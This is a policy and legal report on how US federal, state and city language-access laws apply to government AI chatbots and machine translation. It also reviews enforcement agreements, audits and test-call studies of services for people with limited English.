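SNAP has had its own bilingual rule since 1978. Congress requires states to follow regulations on bilingual staff and printed materials in places where many low-income households speak a language other than English. The duty therefore does not depend on Title VI, and a president cannot revoke it by executive order. eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements* gives the details. As of July 2026, the Department of Agriculture had not amended that section since 2000, and it still referred to paper food coupons and magnetic tapes.

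The SNAP rule counts low-income households that speak the same non-English language and have no adult fluent in English. If a SNAP office serves an area with about 100 such households, the state must provide bilingual staff or interpreters at that office, along with translated application forms, change report forms and notices. For general information about the program, the main threshold is about 5 percent of low-income households in a larger "project area", usually a county.

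The 5 percent threshold is less important than it looks because the rule also requires translated information wherever an office has to provide bilingual service. In a county with 30,000 low-income households, 1,500 Vietnamese-speaking households would meet the threshold, but 100 near a single office are enough to require translated information for the whole county.

A companion regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, applies these language requirements to all "Program informational material". It describes informational activities as those that tell low-income households about eligibility, benefits and how to apply, as a SNAP chatbot does. A state could object that the regulation was meant for leaflets, but "informational material" is broad enough to cover text on a screen. On this reading, a chatbot that answers only in English breaks the rule in any county over the threshold.

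The bilingual rule does not mention machine translation or set a standard for translation quality. The closest thing to a standard is a general requirement in the SNAP application rules that states give applicants and participants "timely, accurate, and fair service" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). States must also consider the needs of several groups, including adults who are not proficient in English. A wrong renewal date is hard to describe as accurate service, whether it appears in Spanish or English, so this requirement addresses errors in general rather than the language gap.

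A SNAP recipient probably could not enforce these rules in court. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Supreme Court made it harder for individuals to sue states for breaking the conditions of federal funding. The Department of Agriculture can still enforce its own rules.

### Jobs and unemployment benefits

The workforce rule is better suited to chatbots. It applies to job centers and training programs funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, and to the state unemployment insurance agencies that are partners in the same system. The Texas Workforce Commission's *EO Letter 01-2024* (2024) explains that the rule defines national-origin discrimination to include discrimination based on limited English proficiency. For these programs, that definition settles a question still open under Title VI, at least while the regulation remains in force.

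The Labor Department's 2016 rule requires recipients to take reasonable steps to provide meaningful access for each person with limited English. As recipients develop new ways to deliver information, they must also take reasonable steps so that people with limited English can still use their services. That requirement predates agency chatbots based on large language models, but it plainly covers them.

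Another provision could apply during a chat. FindLaw's *Discrimination prohibited based on national origin, including limited English proficiency* reproduces the requirement that, once a recipient learns which language a person prefers, it must "convey vital information in that language". A person who types a question about her unemployment claim in Vietnamese has arguably told the agency her preference. If the chatbot replies with an English link, the agency can hardly claim it didn't know, because the conversation is in its own records.

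Communications that contain vital information must also carry a "Babel notice", a short message in several languages on how to get help. The eCFR definition includes notices on websites, in apps and in email. An agency could easily put one at the top of a chat window.

Like the SNAP rule, the workforce rule doesn't mention machine translation. The Labor Department ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations on July 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). That change amended Part 31 of the department's regulations (Department of Labor, 2026), but the workforce language rule is in Part 38, which was still in the eCFR in August.

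### Elections

Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires some states and localities to run elections in other languages as well as English. A locality is covered if more than 10,000 or more than 5 percent of its voting-age citizens belong to one language group and have limited English, and if the group's illiteracy rate is above the national average. The law counts anyone who did not finish fifth grade as illiterate. The Census Bureau updates the list of covered jurisdictions every five years, and the 2021 list had 331.

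In covered places, the duty extends to ballots, forms, instructions, assistance and other "information relating to the electoral process". A county chatbot that explains in English how to register must therefore do so in the covered language too. Under the Justice Department's regulations, translations should be clear, complete and accurate. The regulations don't mention machine translation, but the Department considers whether officials consulted members of the language group. A county that only turned on a translation widget would not have done so.

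Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act protects speakers of Spanish and of Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native languages, but not speakers of Arabic, Russian or Haitian Creole, however many voters speak them. The changes of 2025 and 2026 do not alter it. Because the statute requires help in specified languages, nobody has to prove that an English-only chatbot discriminates by national origin. It expires in 2032 unless Congress renews it.

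### State and city laws

State and local laws matter more now that federal agencies are retreating. The five laws below were all written for offices, telephones and documents, and none mentions chatbots.

| Law | Bodies covered | Languages | Main remedy | Websites and machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Dymally-Alatorre Bilingual Services Act (1973) | State agencies; local agencies have wide discretion | Any language spoken by 5% of the people an office serves | Complaint to the agency | Complaint forms must be online in translation; no rule on machine translation |
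| New York State, Executive Law 202-a (2022) | State agencies that serve the public directly | The 12 most common among LEP residents; agencies may add up to four | Complaint to the agency or the state's Office of Language Access | No rule on machine translation |
| New York City, Local Law 30 (2017) | City agencies that serve the public directly | 10 for commonly distributed documents; telephone interpretation in at least 100 | Complaint through the city's 311 line | A separate 2016 law requires a translation feature on city websites |
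| Washington, DC, Language Access Act (2004) | District agencies and programs, including services they contract out | Any language spoken by 3% of the people served or 500 people, whichever is less | Complaint to the Office of Human Rights | City guidance treats websites as vital documents and calls for human checks |
| New Jersey, language access law (2024) | State agencies that serve the public directly | At least seven | Agency plans and public reports | No rule on machine translation |

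The two ways of choosing languages miss different groups. A statewide list is easy for a vendor to follow, but it misses a town where a less common language is widespread. California's threshold covers such places but can be hard to reach. If an office serves 20,000 people, California requires translated materials in Vietnamese only once 1,000 of them speak it, compared with 500 in Washington.

New York City's website law may do little to make translations accurate. It requires a translation feature, and an agency can provide one by adding a free machine translation widget, even if the widget's Spanish translations are wrong.

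Washington, D.C., has gone furthest in applying an old law to new tools. Its Language Access Act entitles people with limited English to take part in government services at a level "equal to" that of English speakers. The D.C. Office of Human Rights, which handles complaints under the Act, concluded in *Best Practices for Language Access* (2025) that agency websites are vital documents. An agency that uses machine translation on its website should have bilingual staff or professional translators check the text before publication, and should respond promptly when users report errors. Otherwise it risks being found in violation of the law.

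The guidance lists ChatGPT among its examples of translation software, as an earlier guide by the D.C. Office of Human Rights (2023) did. It does not address chatbots that answer questions, but it gives related advice on handheld interpretation devices. Staff may use these devices for directions, general questions and security screening, but should not use them for conversations about legal rights, medical advice, consent, discipline or confidential matters. If the same limits applied to chatbots, a chatbot could tell people where the benefits office is but not whether they have a right to appeal.

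The office's advice on disclaimers seems mistaken. It recommends a disclaimer, translated into the languages an agency encounters most often, stating that the District makes no warranty of the translation's accuracy. English speakers get no such warning about the English page. If a Spanish speaker cannot rely on the text and an English speaker can, their access does not seem equal. A warning is still better than none, but it should include the phone number of someone who can confirm the answer.

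Two of these states also have broader laws that could matter more than their language statutes. California's Government Code section 11135 bars discrimination in programs that the state runs or funds. Its regulations cover discriminatory effects and treat linguistic characteristics as part of ethnic identity, and residents can sue for an order to stop a violation. A Spanish speaker in California may therefore be able to bring roughly the claim that the US Supreme Court rejected under Title VI in *Sandoval*. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination in December 2025, as the federal government was abandoning that approach.

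California also has an AI-specific law. Since 2025, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about benefits have had to disclose it and explain how to reach a human employee. The law does not require that the employee speak the user's language, so someone with limited English may reach an employee they cannot talk to.

### What a contractor owes

Under the workforce rule, as under Title VI, an agency that hires a vendor stays responsible for the chatbot. The rule also explicitly covers "licensing", which is useful because agencies often license software rather than buy it.

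It is less clear whether the vendor itself has any duty. Youdelman and de Kervor say that Title VI and Section 1557 cover organizations under contract to recipients of federal funds. This is too broad when applied to an ordinary software supplier. The Section 1557 regulation defines a recipient as someone to whom federal assistance is "extended directly or indirectly", and it excludes federal procurement contracts from the meaning of assistance. A company that sells a state a chatbot at the market price receives payment for a product, not assistance, even if the state pays with federal money.

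The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* (1986). Disability groups argued that airlines had to obey a civil rights law because they used airports built with federal grants. The Court held that the airport operators were the recipients of the grants and that the airlines only benefited from them. Under that reasoning, a chatbot vendor looks more like a beneficiary than a recipient.

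A company that runs part of the program can be covered itself, as a private insurer that manages Medicaid coverage for a state is. Federal grant rules distinguish between a subrecipient, which carries out part of a public program and may decide who is eligible, and a contractor, which sells the same goods or services to many customers. That test is for managing grants and does not settle a civil rights case, but a vendor that takes over more of an agency's work has a weaker claim to be just a supplier.

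For most vendors, any language duty has to come from the contract. An agency can require the vendor to test every language it offers, keep transcripts in the original language, give notice before changing the underlying model, and fix serious errors within a set time. An agency that signs a standard license without these terms remains legally responsible but may have no power to correct the tool. Residents usually cannot enforce the contract themselves because they are not parties to it.

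### One chatbot under every layer of law

Suppose a state's human services department runs both SNAP and Medicaid and licenses a chatbot from a private vendor. The chatbot retrieves passages from the department's English web pages and uses a language model to write an answer in whatever language the user types. The parent whose SNAP eligibility ends on August 31 asks in Spanish when she has to renew and whether her son will lose Medicaid if she doesn't return a form. The chatbot gives her the August 31 date without mentioning the mid-August deadline, and wrongly tells her that the Medicaid form is optional.

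Title VI applies to the department for the SNAP answer, but she would have to show intentional discrimination, not just a careless mistake. The SNAP bilingual rule applies if her local office serves about 100 Spanish-speaking low-income households. The department can point out that the chatbot answered in Spanish and that the office has Spanish forms and interpreters. Her best argument is that the answer was not "accurate" service, but no SNAP rule required anyone to review the Spanish.

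Much stricter law applies to the Medicaid answer. The chatbot translated English text that was critical to her son's coverage into Spanish, and no qualified translator reviewed it. The department has therefore probably broken the Section 1557 rule, and would have done so even if the answer had been right. She can complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights. Medicaid's own regulations also require the state to give eligibility information in a way that people with limited English can use.

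Section 1557, the stricter rule, may also apply to the chatbot's answers about SNAP. It covers all the operations of a state Medicaid program, and the department might have trouble arguing that a shared chatbot is a Medicaid operation only when it answers Medicaid questions. It also covers everything done by an organization "principally engaged" in health programs, which could include SNAP in a department where Medicaid takes up most of the budget and staff. The department could argue that food assistance is not a health program and that human services is broader than health. A court could accept either argument. An agency could avoid the dispute by applying Section 1557 to the whole chatbot or by keeping Medicaid questions out of it.

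If a government department's chatbot gives a Spanish speaker two wrong answers, her legal options depend on state law. In California, she might sue over the chatbot's effect on Spanish speakers without proving intent, but she would need evidence beyond her own case that its Spanish answers are worse than its English ones. In New York State, she could complain that the department had failed to make vital information available in Spanish, but the department could reply that the law requires it to translate only documents, and that it has done so. If the department belonged to the District of Columbia, she could take the case to the Office of Human Rights and cite that office's guidance on checking machine translation.

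A parent who speaks Mixteco would be in a different position, because her language is on none of the usual lists and may fall short of the SNAP threshold. Section 1557 would still entitle her to reasonable steps to help her with the Medicaid question, because it protects each individual. Since she may not read Mixteco, that would probably mean a qualified interpreter by phone, perhaps one who works through Spanish.

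The vendor probably has no obligations to either parent under these laws. It also could not take over the SNAP interview, because federal rules reserve interviews and eligibility decisions for state employees, with limited exceptions. If the department can demand corrections under the license, the vendor has to fix the Spanish answers. Otherwise, the department can pay for the work, replace the tool or switch off Spanish. Switching off Spanish would end the unreviewed translations, but the department would then have to show that Spanish speakers can get the same information another way.

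## What enforcement records show

For a Spanish speaker who gets a wrong answer from a state's chatbot, most remedies begin with a complaint to a government agency. Public records of past complaints mostly concern courts, hospitals and telephone interpreters, with a few about online systems. The records give some idea of how often people complain, how long they wait and what changes afterwards.

### From complaint to agreement

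Someone who believes a state SNAP agency has discriminated against her can complain to the Department of Agriculture, where civil rights staff at the Food and Nutrition Service investigate. If they find a violation, they must first try to get the state to fix it voluntarily, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. The state faces a hearing and the possible loss of its funding only if that fails. HHS follows much the same steps with hospitals. Agencies also conduct compliance reviews, which do not require a complaint. HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, conducted a joint review of language access in a state's COVID-19 programs.

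Federal agencies hardly ever cut off funding. Melanie Fontes Rainer, who ran HHS's Office for Civil Rights from 2022 to 2025, told Bloomberg Law that defunding a hospital affects patients' access to care, which may defeat the purpose of the law. The problem would be at least as bad with SNAP, since a state that lost its funding because it served Spanish speakers poorly might stop serving them at all. State officials presumably know this, so the threat is not very credible. Cases that produce a result usually end in a negotiated agreement, in which the state promises to take specific steps and the federal agency keeps some right to monitor compliance.

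### New Jersey's courts

The Justice Department's *Title VI of the Civil Rights Act Compliance Efforts* (2024) reports that the Civil Rights Division had worked with courts in more than 20 states by December 2024. New Jersey's case is unusually informative because the Department went back to the same courthouse.

In February 2013 the Department told the state's court administrators about complaints from Monmouth and Mercer counties. The Mercer complaint concerned a single civil case, conducted without an interpreter, that an appeals court sent back to the trial court. The Monmouth complaints alleged broader problems with interpreters and translation. The Department offered to work out a solution instead of opening a formal investigation.

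The Justice Department (2014) closed that review 14 months later with a letter that listed twelve measures, some already under way. Monmouth's courts would put up Spanish signs, train staff to serve people with limited English, and make interpreters available on request. The state had also translated more than 340 forms and brochures into Spanish. The letter contained no finding on whether the courts complied with Title VI. It allowed the Department to ask for updates or reopen the matter, but set no schedule for either.

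The Justice Department later raised further concerns, and the state's courts responded with a language access plan in January 2017, according to the department's *New Jersey Judiciary* (2022). Law360's *Feds, NJ Judiciary Reach Deal Over Language Access Bias* reported that the department was investigating again by 2019 and sent the courts its findings in June 2023. The department found that Monmouth's courts had refused to provide interpreters to help people with forms, had failed to translate or explain vital documents, and had not adequately informed staff of the language policies. The 2014 list had included both interpreters on request and staff training. A court employee also alleged retaliation for reporting the problems, and the 2014 letter had warned against such retaliation.

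The courts settled in August 2024. They agreed to translate vital documents into Spanish, Portuguese, Haitian Creole, Korean and Polish, to review their language plan, to train staff and to pay the employee $89,718. They denied wrongdoing and said many of the improvements were already in place, Law360 reported. The Department was supposed to monitor the agreement for two years, until about August 2026, but no results appear to be public.

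More than eleven years passed between the Department's first letter and the settlement. Monmouth's courts may have kept their 2014 promises for a while and then slipped, or they may never have kept them consistently. It's hard to tell which, because the Department relied on the courts' own reports when it closed the first review.

### A drug treatment court in New York

The Rockland County Drug Treatment Court offers defendants treatment as an alternative to traditional sentencing. According to a complaint that the Justice Department reviewed, people with limited English could not participate fully. The state's court administration took over the program from the county's district attorney in March 2024, during the review, and committed to providing free interpreters for all its proceedings.

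The Justice Department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the agreement that followed in June, is much more specific than the New Jersey letter. The state promised to translate the handbook, participation contract and other documents into Spanish, Creole and Yiddish, and into other languages on request. It would create a webpage for the program in those languages by August 1. A Spanish-speaking treatment provider had already agreed to take participants at no extra cost, and the state would keep a list of services in Creole and Yiddish, with treatment by video if nothing was available locally. Each year officials would use census, court and school data to decide whether to add languages.

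Nearly all of these terms concern what the court must produce. None requires anyone to check the finished translations for accuracy or to report how many people with limited English enter or complete the program. The court could therefore meet every deadline and still have almost no Spanish-speaking participants. A settlement over a chatbot could have the same flaw if it required a Spanish version but no test of the answers.

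The New York agreement was due to expire after one year if the state had substantially met its terms. As in New Jersey, no assessment appears to be public. Some other cases have a publicly recorded resolution. *State Courts*, a page on LEP.gov, lists a May 2019 agreement with the Louisiana Supreme Court, a language access plan the court approved in September 2020, and the Department's January 2023 announcement that it had resolved the matter.

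Enforcement can also change services well beyond the original complaint. In Oklahoma, a 2021 complaint about one family court case in a rural county led the state's court administrators to propose legislation, according to Law360's *Okla. Courts To Expand Non-English Access Under DOJ Deal*. In North Carolina, the Justice Department found that missing language services had led to longer incarcerations and made it harder for people to get protection from domestic violence. The state's courts then extended interpreter coverage to all proceedings. The new policy is a major improvement and has probably made a major difference in practice too, although the Department's announcement includes no figures on how often interpreters appear.

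### Online systems and machine translation

Florida stopped accepting unemployment claims by phone or on paper in August 2011, according to Fox News' *Florida's jobless benefit application violates civil rights, feds say*. By the state's count, up to 40 percent of applicants had been using the phone. That November, a legal aid group complained to the federal Labor Department on behalf of the Miami Workers Center, a nonprofit. In spring 2013, the department found that Florida had violated federal civil rights law. It concluded that the online process was needlessly complex and deterred people from finishing their claims, Common Dreams (2013) reported.

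The decision's finding about translations is especially relevant to chatbots. The Labor Department held that leaving some details out of the translated material denied people meaningful access to vital information, according to HuffPost's *Florida Unemployment Regime Violates Civil Rights Requirements*. People who phoned for help could not get through. Florida officials called the allegations questionable and said the Labor Department had approved the changes before they took effect.

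This is the closest precedent for the parent whose SNAP chatbot gave her the August 31 date in Spanish but left out the mid-August deadline, because Florida had also provided something in the right language and it wasn't enough. The precedent is limited because it was an agency's initial determination, not a court ruling, and Florida's problems went far beyond translation. It would also help the parent much less if the chatbot's English answer had left out the same deadline, since the omission would then not be specific to the Spanish version.

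Hawaii reached an agreement over its unemployment system in 2021, after complaints that eligible noncitizens and people with limited English could not fully use it. According to the Labor Department's *US Department of Labor reaches voluntary conciliation agreement with Hawaii*, the state had to restore non-electronic ways to file claims and appeals, provide vital information in other languages, and periodically review whether its language help was timely, accurate and effective. Restoring non-electronic filing gave people an alternative to the website, much as a handoff to a human would for a chatbot.

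Chi-Ser Tran, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights about a complaint involving machine translation. Her Spanish-speaking client saw a kidney specialist whose office did not provide an interpreter, so the client had to use the Google Translate app to understand the staff. The client complained to HHS and heard nothing until Tran contacted the agency about seven months later. After nearly a year, HHS closed the case because the doctor's office had shut down, without ruling on whether the app was an acceptable substitute for an interpreter. None of these cases involved a chatbot.

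### Why so few people complain

The Department of Agriculture's civil rights office received 6,800 complaints from 2019 to 2024, and 12 of them were about language access. For SNAP, 4 of 775 complaints were about language access. The Commission took the low numbers as "a positive sign" about the Department's past efforts, but cautioned that people with limited English may not know their rights or may struggle to file a complaint.

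In a survey that the Department commissioned in 2023, state SNAP agencies reported translating complaint forms less often than any other vital document. 71 percent translated them, compared with 94 percent for application forms. In a state that doesn't translate its complaint forms, a person might be able to apply for food assistance in Spanish but have to complain about the service in English.

The same survey suggests that disputes over language are more common than the complaint count implies. Of the 49 agencies that responded, 22 said they offered language help because of a court decision, complaint investigation or compliance review. Some of those cases may be decades old or have involved state authorities, so the two figures don't directly conflict. But four federal complaints in six years are a poor measure of how often language problems lead to legal trouble, let alone how often they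 occur.

Many of the complaints came from organizations with lawyers. Besides the Florida case, three groups filed a complaint in May 2023 about unemployment insurance in New York, described in the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Groups File Federal Civil Rights Complaint Against New York State* (2023). The ACLU of North Carolina describes a similar complaint by organizations in that state. Workers sometimes complain themselves, as some did about interpreters in Washington State's workers' compensation program, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Departments of Justice and Labor and Washington State Department of Labor*. Still, a state with no complaints may just have fewer legal aid lawyers.

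Fear can also reduce the numbers. In the Migration Policy Institute's March 2026 webinar *State and Local Language Access Efforts Amid Federal Policy Shifts*, Jodie Stanley, who coordinates language access for Greensboro, North Carolina, said the city's use of its telephone interpreter service had grown steadily in the six years she had tracked it, until it fell for the first time in May 2025. She suspects that some residents no longer feel safe calling the city. An official who saw only the falling numbers might conclude that fewer people needed interpreters.

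Chatbot errors are probably even less likely to lead to complaints than missing interpreters. A patient without an interpreter knows that something has gone wrong, but a parent who gets a fluent answer with the wrong date may find out only when her benefits stop, and even then she may think she misunderstood the rules. A lack of complaints about an agency's Spanish chatbot is therefore very little evidence that it works.

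### Federal oversight of food assistance and hospitals

The Department of Agriculture does not have to wait for complaints. States submit plans every year for running SNAP, and the Food and Nutrition Service has used them to review language services. Its 2023 survey, which 49 of 53 state and territorial agencies answered, found several weaknesses:

| What the agency reported | Agencies, out of 49 |
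|---|---|
| Has a language access plan | 34 |
| Translates documents into Spanish only | 15 |
| Does not evaluate the qualifications of interpreters and translators | 12 |
| Does not evaluate the qualifications of bilingual staff | 16 |
| Sometimes or usually relies on a client's friends or family to communicate | 23 |

*Survey for the Department of Agriculture, from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights.*

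Agencies were describing their own practices, so their actual practices may be worse. Interviews in Massachusetts found some local offices that would never let a child interpret for a parent and others where this happened occasionally. The figures on qualifications also matter for AI, because an agency that does not evaluate its human translators may have nobody it can trust to judge the quality of a chatbot's Vietnamese.

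In August 2025 the Department told the Commission that it had paused federal reviews of these plans until the Justice Department finished its new guidance. The Department was also rewriting its oversight rules to drop disparate impact and look for intentional discrimination. It now measured the success of language access plans by legal compliance, efficiency and "service delivery in English" rather than by the expansion of multilingual services. In January 2026 it said its review of language practices was still under way, and it listed states' confusion over the withdrawn federal guidance among the obstacles to compliance.

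Some of the materials that helped people complain have also disappeared. Gary Hanes, a language access consultant, told the Commission that the Department used to offer its civil rights poster, which explains how to file a complaint, in more than 50 languages. When the Commission was writing its report, the Department's website had the poster only in English and Spanish. Complaint numbers may therefore fall even if service does not improve.

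HHS gave the Commission no information. Its Office for Civil Rights had agreed to take part in a public briefing but withdrew on February 28, 2025, the day news broke of the coming order on English. The Commission relied on public sources, including a Bloomberg Law report that the office received more than 18,000 civil rights complaints in fiscal year 2022. The office had 91 investigators to enforce 55 laws at more than 6,000 hospitals. A former director, Leon Rodriguez, estimated that a complaint could take up to four years to resolve.

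The delays have probably grown since then. The office's backlog rose from 6,532 cases at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 13,274 in May 2025, which HHS attributed to a sharp drop in the number of investigators. These figures cover all kinds of cases, including health privacy, and the number about language is unknown. But the same office enforces the Section 1557 rule on human review of machine translation, so a state that ignored the rule could reasonably expect years to pass before HHS acted on a complaint.

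### California's audits

An audit can find violations that nobody has complained about. The California State Auditor's *Dymally-Alatorre Bilingual Services Act* (2010) examined how well state agencies followed California's bilingual services law, which required them to survey their clients' languages every two years. The State Personnel Board was responsible for making sure they did.

The Board had identified 151 agencies that might have to comply. In 2008, 58 of them carried out the survey, and the Board exempted another 60. The other 33 skipped it without an exemption. The auditor checked eight of the exemptions and found one that was plainly wrong. The Board had exempted the California Housing Finance Agency for having very little contact with people who needed language help, although nearly 16 percent of its public contacts were with Spanish speakers.

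The auditor also examined ten agencies closely. None had adequate procedures for checking whether it had translated the documents the law required. Four had reported inaccurate survey results. At one of them, a prison in Los Angeles County, staff counted 854 contacts with Spanish speakers, but the department reported 333. At the Department of Food and Agriculture, some staff had guessed how well people spoke English from their accent or apparent ethnicity.

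Some errors overstated the shortage of bilingual staff. One Justice Department office in California reported that it was short four bilingual staff when it should have reported no shortage. The Board's formula could also exaggerate shortages. Under that formula, a youth prison in Ventura needed 17 Spanish-speaking staff for about 13 Spanish-speaking contacts a day.

Over about four years, the Board received 43 complaints, even though it ran a toll-free line with options in 12 languages. It usually forwarded them to the agency concerned and did not follow up. One man called repeatedly for almost three weeks because he hadn't received help. The Board's program manager, whose unit had only four staff, blamed a lack of resources.

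The California State Auditor (1999) had already found that some agencies were not fully complying, and the Board had failed to carry out key recommendations from that audit. After the 2010 audit, the Board developed a system for tracking which agencies took part in the surveys, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2010-106 Recommendation 6 Responses*. These findings are too old to describe California's services today, but they are good evidence that agencies can neglect a language law for years while drawing very few complaints.

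### Who is left to enforce the law

According to the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which negotiated the court agreements, lost about 75 percent of its attorneys between January 2025 and the spring of 2026. That figure covers the whole division, so the share of language-access lawyers who left could be larger or smaller. Other civil rights offices shrank too. The Education Department closed 7 of its 12 regional offices, and in spring 2025 callers to HUD's fair housing hotline heard a recording that the number was no longer in use.

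These losses may also weaken settlements the Department has already won, because monitoring an agreement takes staff time for years. The New Jersey agreement still had about 19 months of monitoring left when the cuts began. With fewer lawyers, the Department would also find it harder to take on a chatbot case, which would require people who could test software in several languages as well as argue Title VI.

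Some of the Justice Department's language access experts now work elsewhere. Michael Mulé, who enforced Title VI there for 15 years, left in September 2025 and now trains and advises others on language access. Ana Paula Noguez Mercado, the Department's first language access coordinator, now leads implementation of New Jersey's language law, which covers 24 state bodies. By March 2026, 13 states and the District of Columbia had formal language access policies that applied across their agencies, according to the Migration Policy Institute. These states could take over some of the enforcement work, provided they give their enforcement offices more staff than California gave the Personnel Board.

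## Website audits, test calls and natural experiments

Because so few people complain, researchers have also studied services directly by checking what websites offer, calling helplines as a member of the public would, or comparing places that must provide language help with similar places that don't have to. None of the studies below tested a chatbot, but they tested the kinds of websites and phone lines that a chatbot would supplement or replace.

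### What government and hospital websites offer

For its 2026 report, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights drew a random sample of 80 counties, stratified by the share of residents with limited English, the change in the foreign-born population, and how urban each county was. Staff then examined the homepages of the 80 counties and of 153 hospitals in or near them, along with the SNAP websites of the 31 states those counties are in. On the SNAP sites, they used the page closest to where people log in to apply.

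Staff visited every site twice, once with pop-ups blocked and once without, to distinguish embedded translations from machine translation widgets. The two can look identical, but embedded translations are part of the site and should always load, while pop-up blockers can disable the widgets.

| What the site offered | State SNAP sites (31) | County sites (80) | Hospital sites (153) |
|---|---|---|---|
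| No translation | 13% | 53% | 82% |
| Machine translation widget only | 19% | 44% | 7% |
| Embedded translation only | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 55% | 4% | 8% |
| Phone number for language help, with text in other languages | 45% | 0% | 49% |

*Figures from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, rounded.*

The SNAP sites did best, but mostly for Spanish speakers. Spanish was the only embedded language on 45 percent of them. The Commission also identified the three most common languages among LEP residents of each county and looked for them on the state's SNAP site. The most common language, nearly always Spanish, had an embedded translation or some other resource, such as a phone number, in 80 percent of counties. That fell to about 51 percent for the second language and 39 percent for the third. When the Commission also counted widgets, just over 70 percent of counties had some translation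 in their second and third languages. Chinese and Vietnamese speakers therefore depend more heavily on widgets than Spanish speakers, who often have an alternative.

Georgia's SNAP site shows why users have trouble finding translation widgets. A button that reads "¿Habla Español?" translates the page into Spanish and also opens Google Translate, which offers many more languages. A Vietnamese speaker would have to guess that this button also gives access to a Vietnamese translation.

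The Commission did not test whether any translation was accurate, and it could not rule out that some embedded pages were machine-translated. Only three of the 31 SNAP sites and six of the 80 county sites carried a warning about accuracy. The figures therefore show how often residents could get something in their language, an upper limit on how often they could get something correct. They also describe only one page per site, so an application form or chat window deeper in the site could be better or worse.

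Translation on county websites seemed to reflect local need. Of the counties with the largest shares of residents with limited English proficiency, 32 percent had no translation, compared with 90 percent of those with the smallest. Ten of the 12 rural counties had none.

Hospitals rarely translated their websites, but 88 percent had a statement or phone number about language help, compared with 5 percent of counties. The Commission thinks the likely reason is Section 1557, whose regulations require health programs to post a notice of free language help in at least 15 languages but do not specifically require a translated homepage. Hospitals in counties with few LEP residents were about as likely to have a language resource as those in counties with many, as one would expect if they were following a rule rather than responding to local demand.

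This is only suggestive, because hospitals differ from county governments in many ways. Many hospitals belong to large chains that can write one notice and use it everywhere. The four HCA Healthcare hospitals in the sample, for example, all link to the same notice in 50 languages. Some notices are also of little practical use. On the website of Barnesville Hospital in Ohio, a patient has to go through several pages in English to reach a document that tells her, in 16 other languages, that she can ask for a translator.

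### Community organizations on technology

The Commission also sent a survey to 121 nonprofits that serve people with limited English in or near the sampled counties. Only 20 answered, so their replies are better for identifying problems than for estimating how common those problems are.

Several of the problems would affect chatbots too. Refugee Assistance Partners of NJ described clients who phone a hospital for an appointment, hear a menu in English and Spanish only, and can't get past the first question because they don't know which number to press. Other organizations reported that many older clients struggle with online systems in any language. Some hospitals hand patients a tablet with machine translation, which some organizations welcomed and others criticized for its errors. One organization in the Midwest said staff sometimes used a translation app when they should have called a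 qualified interpreter.

An organization in the West said that schools and county offices often assume Dari, spoken in Afghanistan, is the same as the Farsi spoken in Iran, and call the wrong interpreter. They even send Dari interpreters for proficiency tests in Iranian Farsi. An agency that made the same mistake when testing a chatbot could approve it based on its performance in a variety that the agency's Afghan clients don't speak.

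### Test calls to a Medicaid line

The Commission did not call the phone numbers that websites listed for language help to see who answered. In a test call, a researcher poses as a member of the public, follows a script and records what happens. If callers in two languages make the same request at similar times, the difference in how they are treated is a direct measure of unequal service.

UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, has tested Florida's Medicaid call center this way three times. For its *One Year Later* (2025), two staff members made 173 calls in English and 175 in Spanish. They spread the calls across the working week, starting at 9 a.m., 11 a.m., 1 p.m. and 3 p.m., and made the same menu choices each time except for the language.

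| Round | Average wait, English | Average wait, Spanish | Calls cut off, English | Calls cut off, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 36 minutes | nearly 2.5 hours | 10% | 30% |
| January 2024 | 66 minutes | 47 minutes | about 80% | about 80% |
| August 2024–February 2025 | 13 minutes | 54 minutes | 5% | 45% |

*UnidosUS test calls. Waits are for calls that reached a person.*

The 2023 waits come from UnidosUS's *Long and Discriminatory Delays at Florida's Call Center*, which relied on only 40 calls. The 2025 report gives them as 34 minutes and two hours, so they are best treated as approximate. The last round included many more calls, and its gap is too wide to be due to chance. Spanish calls that the line cut off lasted six minutes on average, but one lasted more than two hours.

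UnidosUS's *Follow-Up* (2024) reports that Spanish speakers had the shorter average wait in the middle round. But the line cut off about four in five calls in both languages, and the averages cover only the few that got through. The reversal also shows how misleading a single round can be, since an official who saw only the January 2024 waits might have concluded that Florida had solved the problem.

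*Call Center Data Shows Trends Across States* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2024) pointed out that official statistics can hide a gap like this because they average over all callers. If one Florida caller in ten had used the Spanish line during the last round, the overall average wait would have been about 17 minutes, which sounds acceptable. A chatbot's overall accuracy score can hide poor Spanish answers in the same way.

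UnidosUS campaigns on this issue, and its callers knew what the test was for. This matters less than it might in other tests because a caller cannot easily influence the wait in a phone queue. More importantly, the callers hung up as soon as a person answered, to avoid taking time from real applicants, so the tests did not measure whether Spanish speakers got correct answers once they reached someone.

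### Test calls to hospitals

Two studies of cancer care went further and recorded whether callers got what they asked for. In the first, researchers posing as patients called the general information lines of 144 randomly selected hospitals in 12 states and asked about treatment for colon, lung or thyroid cancer (Michigan Medicine, *Language barriers in cancer care*). Staff gave callers a next step in 94 percent of English calls, 38 percent of Spanish calls and 28 percent of Mandarin calls (Chen, Banerjee, He and colleagues, 2023, *Hidden Disparities*).

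In the second study, *Access to New Clinic Appointments for Patients With Cancer*, callers tried to get appointments using the clinic phone numbers that hospital staff had given out in the first. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) counted a call as successful if the caller got an appointment date or instructions for scheduling one. Callers opened with "Speak Spanish?" or "Speak Chinese?" in English, then continued in their own language, through an interpreter if the clinic provided one.

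| Language of caller | Hospital line gave a next step | Clinic gave a date or instructions | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 61% (245 of 399 calls) | 57% |
| Spanish | 38% | 36% (110 of 302 calls) | 14% |
| Mandarin | 28% | 19% (54 of 284 calls) | 5% |

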